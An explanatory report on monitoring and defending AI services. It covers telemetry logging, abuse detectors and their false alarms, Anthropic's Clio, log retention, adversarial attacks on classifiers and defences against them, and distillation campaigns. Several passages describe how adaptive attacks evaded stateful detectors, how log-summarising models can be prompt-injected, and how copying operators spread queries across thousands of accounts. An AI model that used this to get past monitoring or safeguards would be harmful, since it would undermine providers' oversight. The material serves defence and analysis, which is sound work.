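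Logs are easier to search and compare if different programs write them in the same form. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its activity, is developing conventions for language models. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for a single call to a model, named after the type of operation and the model requested. A sample entry in the OpenTelemetry field list contains a user's question about the weather in Paris, the model's call to a weather tool with "Paris" as the argument, and the tool's output (rainy, 57°F). In the refund case, the same structure would hold the hotel review and the order that followed it.

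OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes the event that stores the chat history opt-in and the type of operation a required field. An earlier edition, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, told toolmakers to let users switch off the capture of prompts, partly because people type personal information into them. The opt-in default protects privacy, but a deployer who never changes it will have no record of the hidden instructions. A sensible compromise is to store the text separately from the other telemetry, which the convention allows, so that engineers can check timings and errors every day while only investigators can open the conversations.

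OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still has the status "Development" and advises existing tools against moving to a newer version by default. Two services may therefore keep recording the same event differently for some time.

### Telling end users apart

A provider can see that a request came from the airline's account, but not which passenger typed it. If one passenger keeps asking for help with a nerve agent, the provider may have to choose between ignoring the requests and cutting off the airline. To address this, OpenAI provides a field called safety_identifier, in which the deployer sends a stable code for each end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises deployers to create the code by hashing the username or e-mail address, which turns it into a fixed string that is hard to reverse. For visitors who have not logged in, a deployer can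 send a session code.

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 receives errors and a warning e-mail. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access. If the requests include user identifiers, OpenAI can block the individual user instead. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many providers, similarly warns in *User tracking* that requests without an identifier share one identity, so a single user's violation can block the whole account.

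A hashed e-mail address is not anonymous, because anyone who obtains the log and has a list of addresses can hash each one and look for matches. The deployer can prevent this by including a secret key in the hash calculation and storing the key separately from the log.

The scheme also relies on the deployer's effort and honesty. OpenAI recommends the identifier but does not require it, and a deployer has to send it separately to each of OpenAI's interfaces. A blocked passenger who opens a new account with the airline gets a new code, so OpenAI asks deployers to prevent this. A deployer that is a front for abuse could invent a new user for every request. Mistaken blocks are also hard to correct, because OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier.

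### Why most alarms are false

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A detector that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones would raise 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day. Its precision, the share of alarms that are true, would be 95 ÷ 10,095, or 0.94%.

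In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, s the share of these that the detector catches, and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = sp ÷ (sp + f(1 − p)).

Catching every harmful request would raise the detector's precision only to 0.99%, because the false alarms would remain. To make half the alarms true, the provider would have to cut the false-positive rate to about one in 105,000 legitimate requests. At the current rate, reviewers spending three minutes on each alarm would need about 505 hours to review one day's alarms, which is a full shift for 63 people.

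A second, more careful check on the flagged requests can remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 90 true and 100 false alarms remain. Precision rises to 47%, and one day's alarms take nine and a half hours to read, but the provider now misses ten harmful requests a day instead of five. Some services run a further check before the user sees anything, as OpenAI does when it delays the answer to a suspicious request.

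This calculation assumes that the two stages err independently, so that a legitimate request wrongly flagged by the first is no more likely than any other to be wrongly flagged by the second. In practice, false alarms tend to have causes that may affect both stages. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found in *Clio* that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures. A second model given text about attacks and damage points may well make the same mistake. If it keeps 30% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 3,000 remain and precision falls to 3%. A provider therefore needs to measure the second stage on requests that the first has already flagged, because testing it on ordinary traffic will greatly underestimate its error rate on those requests.

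Counting alarms per user also helps. Suppose the 10 million requests come from a million users who send ten each. If errors are independent, an innocent user has about a 1.2 in 10 million chance of triggering three or more alarms in a day, so the service would wrongly single out one user about every eight days. It would almost certainly catch an attacker who sends 20 harmful requests from one account. But someone who runs a *Dungeons & Dragons* game every evening might trigger three alarms each time, and an attacker who spreads 100 requests over 50 accounts sends only two from each, too few to trigger three alarms.

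### Reading millions of conversations

Alarms cover only the kinds of abuse that somebody built a detector for. To find other kinds, a provider has to look at ordinary traffic, but it cannot read all of it. A random sample shows what most people do with a model but is a poor way to find rare abuse. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing no harmful requests. A provider would need to read about 300,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

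Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, uses language models to read a random sample of conversations. A small, cheap model answers set questions about each one, such as what the user asked for, and ordinary code records simple facts such as the number of messages. The model might summarise a request for keywords to promote a named garden shop as "the user wants search keywords for a garden business".

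Another program turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. Clio then groups the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats. A stronger model reads some of the summaries from each cluster and writes a title and a short description. A large sample can produce thousands of clusters, so a model also groups them into broader categories, and those into still broader ones, which an analyst can browse from the top down. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices.

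The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in 15 languages. It assigned 94% of them to the correct one of 20 broad categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to the models' tendency to avoid such material, which also lowered the quality of the test data. The lower accuracy is a handicap for a security tool, because harmful material is the most important to sort correctly. Human reviewers also checked summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. The most common error was leaving out some of the user's requests when summarising a long conversation.

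In research use, four measures protect privacy:

- The first model leaves private details out of its summaries.
- Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
- The model that describes clusters must also omit private information.
- Another model checks the finished descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something.

Tamkin and colleagues tested this on 5,000 conversations, using an automated auditor that scored text from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries scored 1 or 2. No cluster description scored below 4.

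When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final check, and it can trace results to individual accounts. Privacy then depends mainly on who has access, which Anthropic limits to a small number of authorised staff. Used this way, Clio can find campaigns that no single conversation reveals. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but Anthropic's staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. Staff also found accounts reselling access to Claude. Anthropic does not ban accounts based on a cluster alone, so staff make these decisions.

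Clio is much less useful against a lone attacker. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it finds only patterns across many conversations and would miss a single case of extreme misuse. If the hundred harmful requests in the earlier example had nothing in common, they would probably be scattered among thousands of clusters.

### After Clio

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use its results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 and received only the cluster descriptions and counts. Anthropic's staff first reviewed every description and withheld those that explained how users got around its safeguards. The company passes clusters that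 reveal misuse to its safeguards team.

The pilot also revealed a risk of overstating abuse. In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic warns that a model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however small. It also warns that cluster descriptions sometimes exaggerate safety issues, partly because the model's instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. An analyst who takes these descriptions at face value could conclude that abuse is far more common than it is. Anthropic recommends giving the model a "nothing notable" option or running a separate classifier first.

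Before releasing the results, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. They could not identify any, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project through distinctive phrases in its description. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested an attack on a local copy of Clio. An outsider who could add conversations to the sample and already knew a few facts about a person recovered that person's medical history in up to 65% of artificial test chats. Anthropic accepts that somebody could plant conversations but thinks it would be extremely hard in practice, because the attacker would not know when a study was taking place and the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and human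 review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, might learn about a study in advance, and that the audit did not consider such an attacker.

Both results can be right, because the Imperial team worked only from published data while Annamalai and colleagues assumed a more powerful attacker. They disagree about how far a provider can rely on an attack being impractical. A formal guarantee would avoid that question. Differential privacy, for instance, mathematically limits how much any one person's data can change what is published. Tamkin and colleagues thought such guarantees were hard to apply to free-text descriptions, but Annamalai and colleagues point to a system, URANIA, that provides formal guarantees.

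### How long to keep the logs

Retention periods became a commercial dispute in June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it would keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days and then delete them automatically, unless a safety investigation or legal duty required longer retention. Eligible customers could still use earlier models with zero data retention, under which the provider does not store the prompt or answer after replying, but Anthropic would not offer this for the new models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that the new rule overrode zero-retention agreements customers had already negotiated. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon's cloud service blocked requests to either model unless the customer had agreed to share data with the provider.

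The argument for keeping logs is that some attacks become visible only over time. According to Amazon's announcement of the models, as quoted on Hacker News, retention lets Anthropic detect misuse that does not show in a single exchange. By the same reasoning, 30 days of logs may be too little. Somebody who asks one innocent-looking question a week for 20 weeks never has more than five in a 30-day log. The intruder in Anthropic's September report used a stolen AI key for about three weeks, which would only just fit in that log. Old logs also let a provider search for earlier uses of a newly discovered jailbreak and work out who else was affected.

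Customers who want minimal retention argue that a provider cannot leak, misread or hand over what it never stored. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* describes regulated professions' concern that privileged legal communications, medical records and financial data would stay on Anthropic's servers for at least a month, and that people might review them if a filter flagged them. A lawyer who has promised a client that no outsider will see a document is still bound by that promise even if the provider means well.

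A court can also override a deletion policy. In May 2025 a US federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted the logs as evidence in a copyright case they had brought. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. Its duty to preserve new logs ended that September. The order did not affect API customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs.

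A provider can still do some monitoring under zero retention. A filter can examine a request while the service processes it, and the service can record the verdict, the account and the number of tokens without storing the text. These records are enough to detect a flood of requests or a run of refusals. However, reviewers cannot check whether an alarm was false, because the provider has not kept the conversations. Anthropic also excludes trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements from Clio.

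Both large American providers have since tried to prevent misuse without holding customers' data themselves. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which monitors for misuse without retaining customers' prompts and answers. In September, after customers complained, Anthropic dropped the 30-day retention requirement for the 5.1 versions of its models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the records in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic planned to offer it from the autumn, and claims that it is as private as zero retention and prevents abuse as well as any existing method.

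That claim is easier to believe for some threats than for others. A company whose key has been stolen wants the thief found and will presumably share its records with investigators, but a customer who is the attacker has reason to delete them. A provider that cannot combine different customers' records will also find it harder to spot a campaign spread across several of them. It therefore seems reasonable for providers to reserve such arrangements for organisations whose identity they have checked, and to keep logs for anonymous or new accounts.

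### Protecting the log itself

At 10 million requests a day, a 30-day log holds 300 million exchanges, and a one-year log holds 3.65 billion. An intruder who copies the log gets every exchange in it, so a shorter retention period limits the damage. Operators can also remove passwords and card numbers before they write an entry. Pillar Security's *Data Exfiltration via Monitoring / Telemetry*, an entry in the company's catalogue of risks, recommends restricting what telemetry contains, auditing who has access to it, and raising an alert when an unusual amount of data leaves the log.

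Employees are also a risk. Anthropic allows a small number of designated staff to read flagged conversations in a secure environment and, according to Forrester, says it records all human access to the data retained for its Mythos-class models. These access records are useful only if someone other than the people reading the data checks them.

Telemetry can also leak without a break-in. ATLAS describes how researchers found that Proofpoint's e-mail filter put its model's scores in message headers, where recipients could read them. They collected a large set of scores by sending many e-mails through the system. Such scores are useful to attackers as well as investigators, so they belong in a log that customers cannot see.

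Finally, a language model that reads the logs will read some text written by attackers. A prompt that fails to influence the main model may still influence the model that summarises the logs. Annamalai and colleagues consider prompt injection an understudied risk in systems like Clio. An operator should therefore give the summarising model only the tools it needs, and have people check some of its summaries against the original conversations.

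## Can a classifier be protected from inputs built to fool it?

A log helps a provider notice an attack, but the attacker may already have succeeded by then. One wrong verdict from a photo site's filter, a malware scanner or a bank's fraud model can be enough. Providers can train the model to resist altered inputs, clean inputs before the model processes them, or watch for the experiments an attacker runs beforehand. Researchers have mostly tested these defences on images, because changes to an image are easy to measure.

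### How an attacker searches without seeing the weights

Suppose a classifier f gives an image x the correct label. An adversarial example is a slightly different image x′ that gets another label:

f(x′) ≠ f(x), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The second condition limits the size of the change. In the most common version, no colour value may change by more than ε. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and a typical ε is 8/255 of that range, or 8 steps, a change people rarely notice.

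An attacker who has the weights can calculate the gradient, which shows how the model's error responds to a tiny change in each colour value. An attacker with only black-box access has to estimate it by submitting several slightly altered copies of an image and comparing the scores. They then move the image a small step in the most promising direction and repeat the process. The estimate is accurate only close to the current image, so the copies must be nearly identical, and every step needs a new batch.

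A service that returns only the label hides most of this information, because a tiny change to the input rarely alters the label. The attacker can still recover a rough score by submitting many nearby images and counting how often each label comes back. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a method called NES that by default uses 50 queries for each such estimate. Other methods work along the boundary between two labels, where small changes do alter the label.

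Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, measured how many queries several attack methods needed to make an undefended classifier give a particular wrong label. The table shows medians for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (32 pixels wide) and ImageNet (224 pixels wide in this test).

| Search method | Service returns | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, score version | Scores | 1,961 | 10,213 |
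| NES, label version | Label only | 6,447 | More than 100,000 |
| ECO | Scores | 760 | 3,066 |
| HopSkipJump | Label only | 957 | 12,625 |

Withholding the scores made NES need more than three times as many queries on the small CIFAR-10 images and more than nine times as many on the ImageNet photographs. But an attacker can choose the best method for what the service returns. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump, the better method without scores, needed only about a quarter more queries than ECO, the better method with them. On ImageNet, it needed roughly four times as many. This comparison is approximate because the two methods use different measures of the size of a change.

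A rounded score reveals less to an attacker than a full score but more than a label. If the service rounds to the nearest per cent, an attacker cannot see a score move from 0.912 to 0.914, so they have to make larger changes or submit more copies. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, say that cutting off digits or adding noise easily defeats attacks that rely on scores. Even if they are right, the attacker can switch to a method that needs only labels.

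Hidden scores and rate limits do not affect an attacker who prepares the altered input on a substitute model, so the classifier itself has to resist the input.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct label for each altered image. The aim is to find weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

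Here y is the correct label, δ the change to the image, and ℓ the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The inner maximisation looks for the most damaging change within the limit, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. Finding the true maximum is impractical, so developers approximate it. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), standard versions use a 10-step attack on each training image. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, as does updating the weights, so training takes about 11 times as much computation as usual. The finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size.

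The RobustBench leaderboard ranks such models by robust accuracy, the share of test images they classify correctly under attack. The attacker has the model's weights and may change each colour value by up to 8/255. In April 2026 the leading CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images. An ordinary model scored 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. A well-known adversarially trained model from 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and the record in late 2020 was 65.87%. The current leader dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026, so progress seems to have slowed considerably.

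An attacker with access to the weights can therefore still fool the best model on more than a quarter of the images. Attackers without that access do much worse. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested black-box attacks, many of them prepared on substitute models, against two versions of a widely used network. Most succeeded between 44% and almost 100% of the time on the ordinary version, but only about 1–4% on an adversarially trained one. This is probably the best argument for adversarial training in a service that keeps its weights secret.

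Robust models lose more ordinary accuracy than the leaderboard suggests. The top model is only 1.1 percentage points behind the ordinary one, but it is a much larger network and its developers trained it on 300 million additional synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. At the 8/255 limit, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, the gap was 8.5 points. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. When only exact matches are counted, the CIFAR-100 gap narrows to 14 points and the other two stay almost the same.

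For a service that classifies a million images a day, losing 8 percentage points of accuracy means 80,000 more mistakes a day, nearly all of them affecting honest users. That loss may be acceptable for a filter that criminals constantly probe, but hardly for an app that sorts holiday photographs.

Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change the developer trained on. The stickers that fooled a road-sign classifier covered only part of the sign, but they changed the pixels there by far more than 8 steps. The people who wore masks to get past ID.me's face check did not keep to such a limit either.

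### Transforming the input

A service can also try to remove the attacker's change before classifying the image. It might compress or blur the image, reduce the number of colours, or have a generative model redraw it. Compression and blurring take very little computing time but can remove details that the classifier needs, such as small print on a sign. Redrawing preserves more of the image, but the service has to run another large model for every query.

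Many of these defences looked effective because they prevented attackers from calculating a useful gradient. Images that fooled the model still existed, but the usual attack software could no longer find them. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly by estimating the gradient in other ways.

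RobustBench therefore restricts which defences it accepts. According to its documentation, defences that rely on randomness or run an optimisation procedure at query time often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. RobustBench makes an exception for defences with a provable guarantee, such as randomised smoothing (Cohen et al., 2019).

### Randomised smoothing

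With randomised smoothing, the service makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The answer cannot change as long as the attacker moves the image by less than

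R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The distance is Euclidean: the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because the variable falls below 1.28 in 90% of cases.

If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the noisy copies shift by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the leading label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). Setting these probabilities equal and solving for r gives the formula for R.

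With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so a change of length 0.64 spread evenly across them alters each by 0.64/√3,072, or about 3 steps out of 255. On an ImageNet photograph, it alters each value by less than half a step. Changing every value in the CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps gives a distance of 1.74, well outside the guarantee.

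The noise reduces accuracy, since a standard deviation of 0.5 is half the range from black to white. Adding noise raises σ but usually lowers pA, so the developer cannot enlarge the radius indefinitely. The method also takes more computation, because the service has to estimate pA by running the classifier on many noisy copies of each input. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the same label, a cautious lower bound for pA is about 0.87, which reduces R to 0.56. The certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, not that it is correct.

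Models with provable robustness to the leaderboard's kind of change, where every colour value may move a little, have lost even more accuracy. One model listed on RobustBench, published in 2020, provably classifies 32.24% of images correctly under any such change, but it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

### Detecting the search from similar queries

Stateful detection looks for the series of nearly identical queries that a black-box search sends. In the system that Chen and colleagues proposed, a neural network turns each image into an embedding of 256 numbers that changes little if the image is slightly rotated. The service calculates the average distance between each new query's embedding and the 50 nearest from earlier queries by the same account. If the average is below a threshold, the service closes the account. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of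 ordinary training images.

On CIFAR-10, the label version of NES needed an average of 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 alarms, while the Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both attacks eventually succeeded every time, so the only protection was the cost of replacing closed accounts. Both triggered about one alarm per 51 queries, which is nearly the maximum for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. An attack that uses fewer queries therefore needs fewer accounts, and later researchers reduced that number to between 2 and 21.

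Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to detect similar queries even when they come from different accounts. It rounds an image's colour values so that tiny changes disappear, then slides a window along the image, 20 values wide for CIFAR-10. At each position, it hashes the window's contents with a secret value. The 50 highest hashes form the image's fingerprint. Blacklight rejects a query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with that of any earlier query.

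The team tested five attacks on four image classifiers. Blacklight detected every attack, usually within seven queries, although the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. When it rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images. The fingerprints of a million queries take about 2 GB, and the service does not need to keep the images, which avoids some of the privacy problems of a full log.

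Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence and tried to evade it by rotating their queries, shifting them or adding noise. Some knew every setting except the secret value. Blacklight still caught every transformed attack that would have succeeded. An attacker who waited for the daily deletion of old fingerprints would have needed about three years.

### How stateful detection failed

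In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) then attacked Blacklight and three other stateful defences, including the one by Chen and colleagues. Standard attacks on Blacklight had a success rate of 0%. After the researchers adapted the attacks, at least one succeeded 99% of the time or more against every combination of defence and dataset they tried. The additional queries would have cost $1 to $18 at commercial prices.

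The defences failed because each rejection or acceptance showed the attacker whether a query was too similar to an earlier one. The attacker can use this to keep queries just different enough to pass but still close enough to be useful. A secret value in the hash calculation does not prevent this, because the attacker does not need to know how the defence measures similarity.

Feng and colleagues tightened Blacklight's threshold so that it also rejected queries that were less alike, but every attack they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The change also raised the false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million images. For a service with 10 million queries a day, that would mean 90,000 wrongful rejections instead of 20,000. Some legitimate queries, such as successive frames from a security camera, are bound to be similar.

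A provider can make its reactions to suspected attacks less informative. Chen and colleagues suggested closing an account after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker does not know which query triggered the alarm. Li and colleagues considered returning misleading answers but chose to reject queries instead, partly because deception requires more computation and record-keeping. Deception would also give wrong answers to honest users whom the detector flagged by mistake.

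Later defences analyse an attacker's whole sequence of queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) proposes this because, it argues, comparing a query with single earlier ones produces unpredictable false alarms and is easy for attackers to adapt to. Lee and colleagues also use the order of the model's scores. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so successive scores are related in a way that they believe the scores of camera frames are not. Their system first groups similar queries, using a comparison with hidden random elements, and then checks the scores in each group. It found up to 100% of attack sequences with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with up to 42% for earlier systems, and it withstood Feng and colleagues' adaptive attack.

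These results come from the designers' own tests, as Blacklight's first results did, and a false-positive rate of 6% is still too high for automatic bans. Blacklight still works against attackers who don't adapt to it. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that it detected 95–100% of the competing attacks, but the researchers' own method evaded Blacklight after they had adapted the method to it. Stateful detection is therefore still useful against people who run standard attack software, but a provider should assume that a skilled attacker can evade it.

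### Malware and fraud

How well these results carry over to other classifiers is less clear. One of the defences that Feng and colleagues broke protects a malware detector for industrial devices. The detector arranges a program's bytes in a grid, much like an image, and compares the grids. One standard attack succeeded 91% of the time without adaptation, and adapted attacks reached 100%. These attacks only changed numbers in the grid, while a criminal also needs the altered program to run and do its damage, so a real attack should be harder than these figures suggest. But a malware author may be able to add a lot of harmless content to a file, which a limit that allows only small changes would not cover.

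A fraud model uses a payment's amount, time, shop and account history. A fraudster can choose some of these freely but cannot change others, so a defence should cover realistic combinations of changes instead of equally small changes to every number. Similarity between payments is also a poor sign of an attack, because thousands of honest customers make almost identical payments. OWASP says rate limits may be impractical for fraud detection that has to respond immediately. A bank can compensate by asking for a second proof of identity before a large or unusual transfer, whatever the model's output.

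### How to test a defence

Stateful detection, like many earlier defences, was published and then broken. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences in 2020, although most of the designers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks, perhaps because designers tend to test the attacks they had in mind when they built the defence.

A defence's score can fall sharply when it faces a more suitable attack than those in the standard test. RobustBench lists four defences, published in 2019 or 2020, with robust accuracy between 0% and 1.35%. Another, from 2021, scored 71.28% in the standard test and 64.20% after a more suitable attack. The score of MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a finished model, fell from 75.28% to 73.10%, and it lost first place. Bunzel, who uses only the standard scores, still counts it as the most robust.

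The standard test is AutoAttack, a set of four automated attacks, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) shows that it was still the reference in September 2026. It makes results comparable and catches careless claims, but a good score is only an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack can lower it. According to RobustBench, tailored attacks are valuable but slow, and nobody can standardise them. Even the automated test takes so much computing time that *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ran it on only a quarter of the test images.

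A provider should therefore have its defence attacked by people who did not build it but know its full design, and let them adapt to what they see. They should attack the complete service, because Feng and colleagues found a weakness in how the defences responded. The provider also needs to know the false-positive rate on its own traffic, including traffic from customers who legitimately send similar inputs, and the accuracy of an undefended model of the same design. The attackers should report how many queries and accounts each success required and how much money it cost. A bank can compare a cost of $18 with the value of a fraudulent transfer, but it learns very little from a 0% success rate for attackers who did not adapt.

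## How can a copying campaign be recognised in ordinary traffic?

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation is adversarial when the owner of the larger model has not allowed it. As with other kinds of model extraction, the evidence of adversarial distillation is in the series of queries, which came from thousands of accounts in the largest campaigns.

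### The known campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used proxy services that resell access to Western models. These services open accounts in bulk and spread requests across them and several cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

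In September, Anthropic reported copying campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the largest such campaign it had measured. It also said that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. According to Anthropic, SenseTime had bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries such as routing services. Monitoring helps little in such a case, because the company that trains on the transcripts may never have sent the queries.

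Other providers have reported smaller numbers. Google counted over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model in a single campaign, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts to extract its models' protected reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before answering, which the provider withholds. The activity began on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests with a telltale pattern from more than 4,000 users. It then found related prompts from more than 15,000 users, and says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July.

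The US government has made broader accusations. In a joint advisory of 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that distillation is the core of these companies' model development and that the Chinese government probably knows about it.

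### How investigators attribute a campaign

In February, Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, request metadata, technical infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Metadata from another group matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of the MiniMax campaign matched MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

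These claims are specific, but outsiders cannot check them without the logs. OpenAI disclosed less. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence linking a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, and declined to say more for security reasons. OpenAI acknowledges that the operators may not all have belonged to one group. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI did not say how many of the users were linked to Moonshot or how many attempts succeeded.

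Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. That month, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers had pointed to a lack of evidence for the US government's claims about the model. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the joint advisory the day after it appeared. The ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

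Outsiders can at least compare the dates in the advisory, some of which are puzzling. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later version, but then the stated period is wrong. The agencies also say that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable came out in June 2026, Anthropic switched it off for part of that month, and K3 appeared in July, so Moonshot would have had very little time to do this.

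Researchers can also look for traces of one model's text in another. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI*, an Italian news report, describes a study that tested Kimi K3 on passages of reasoning by Claude and GPT models. Some passages were up to about a million times easier to extract from K3 than from the next closest model. This suggests K3's training data contained such text but does not show who collected it. Moonshot could have obtained it through fraudulent accounts, bought it from a reseller or found it on public websites.

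The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic competes with the companies it named and used its February findings to argue for export controls on chips. An independent examiner with access to the logs could settle much of this dispute, but no provider has announced such an examination.

### Why limits on single accounts miss a campaign

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages 667 per account. A developer who uses a coding assistant can send that many in a few days. A quota of 10,000 requests a month would be 15 times what the average account sent during the whole campaign. To limit the same accounts to one million exchanges in total, Anthropic would have had to cap every customer at about 42.

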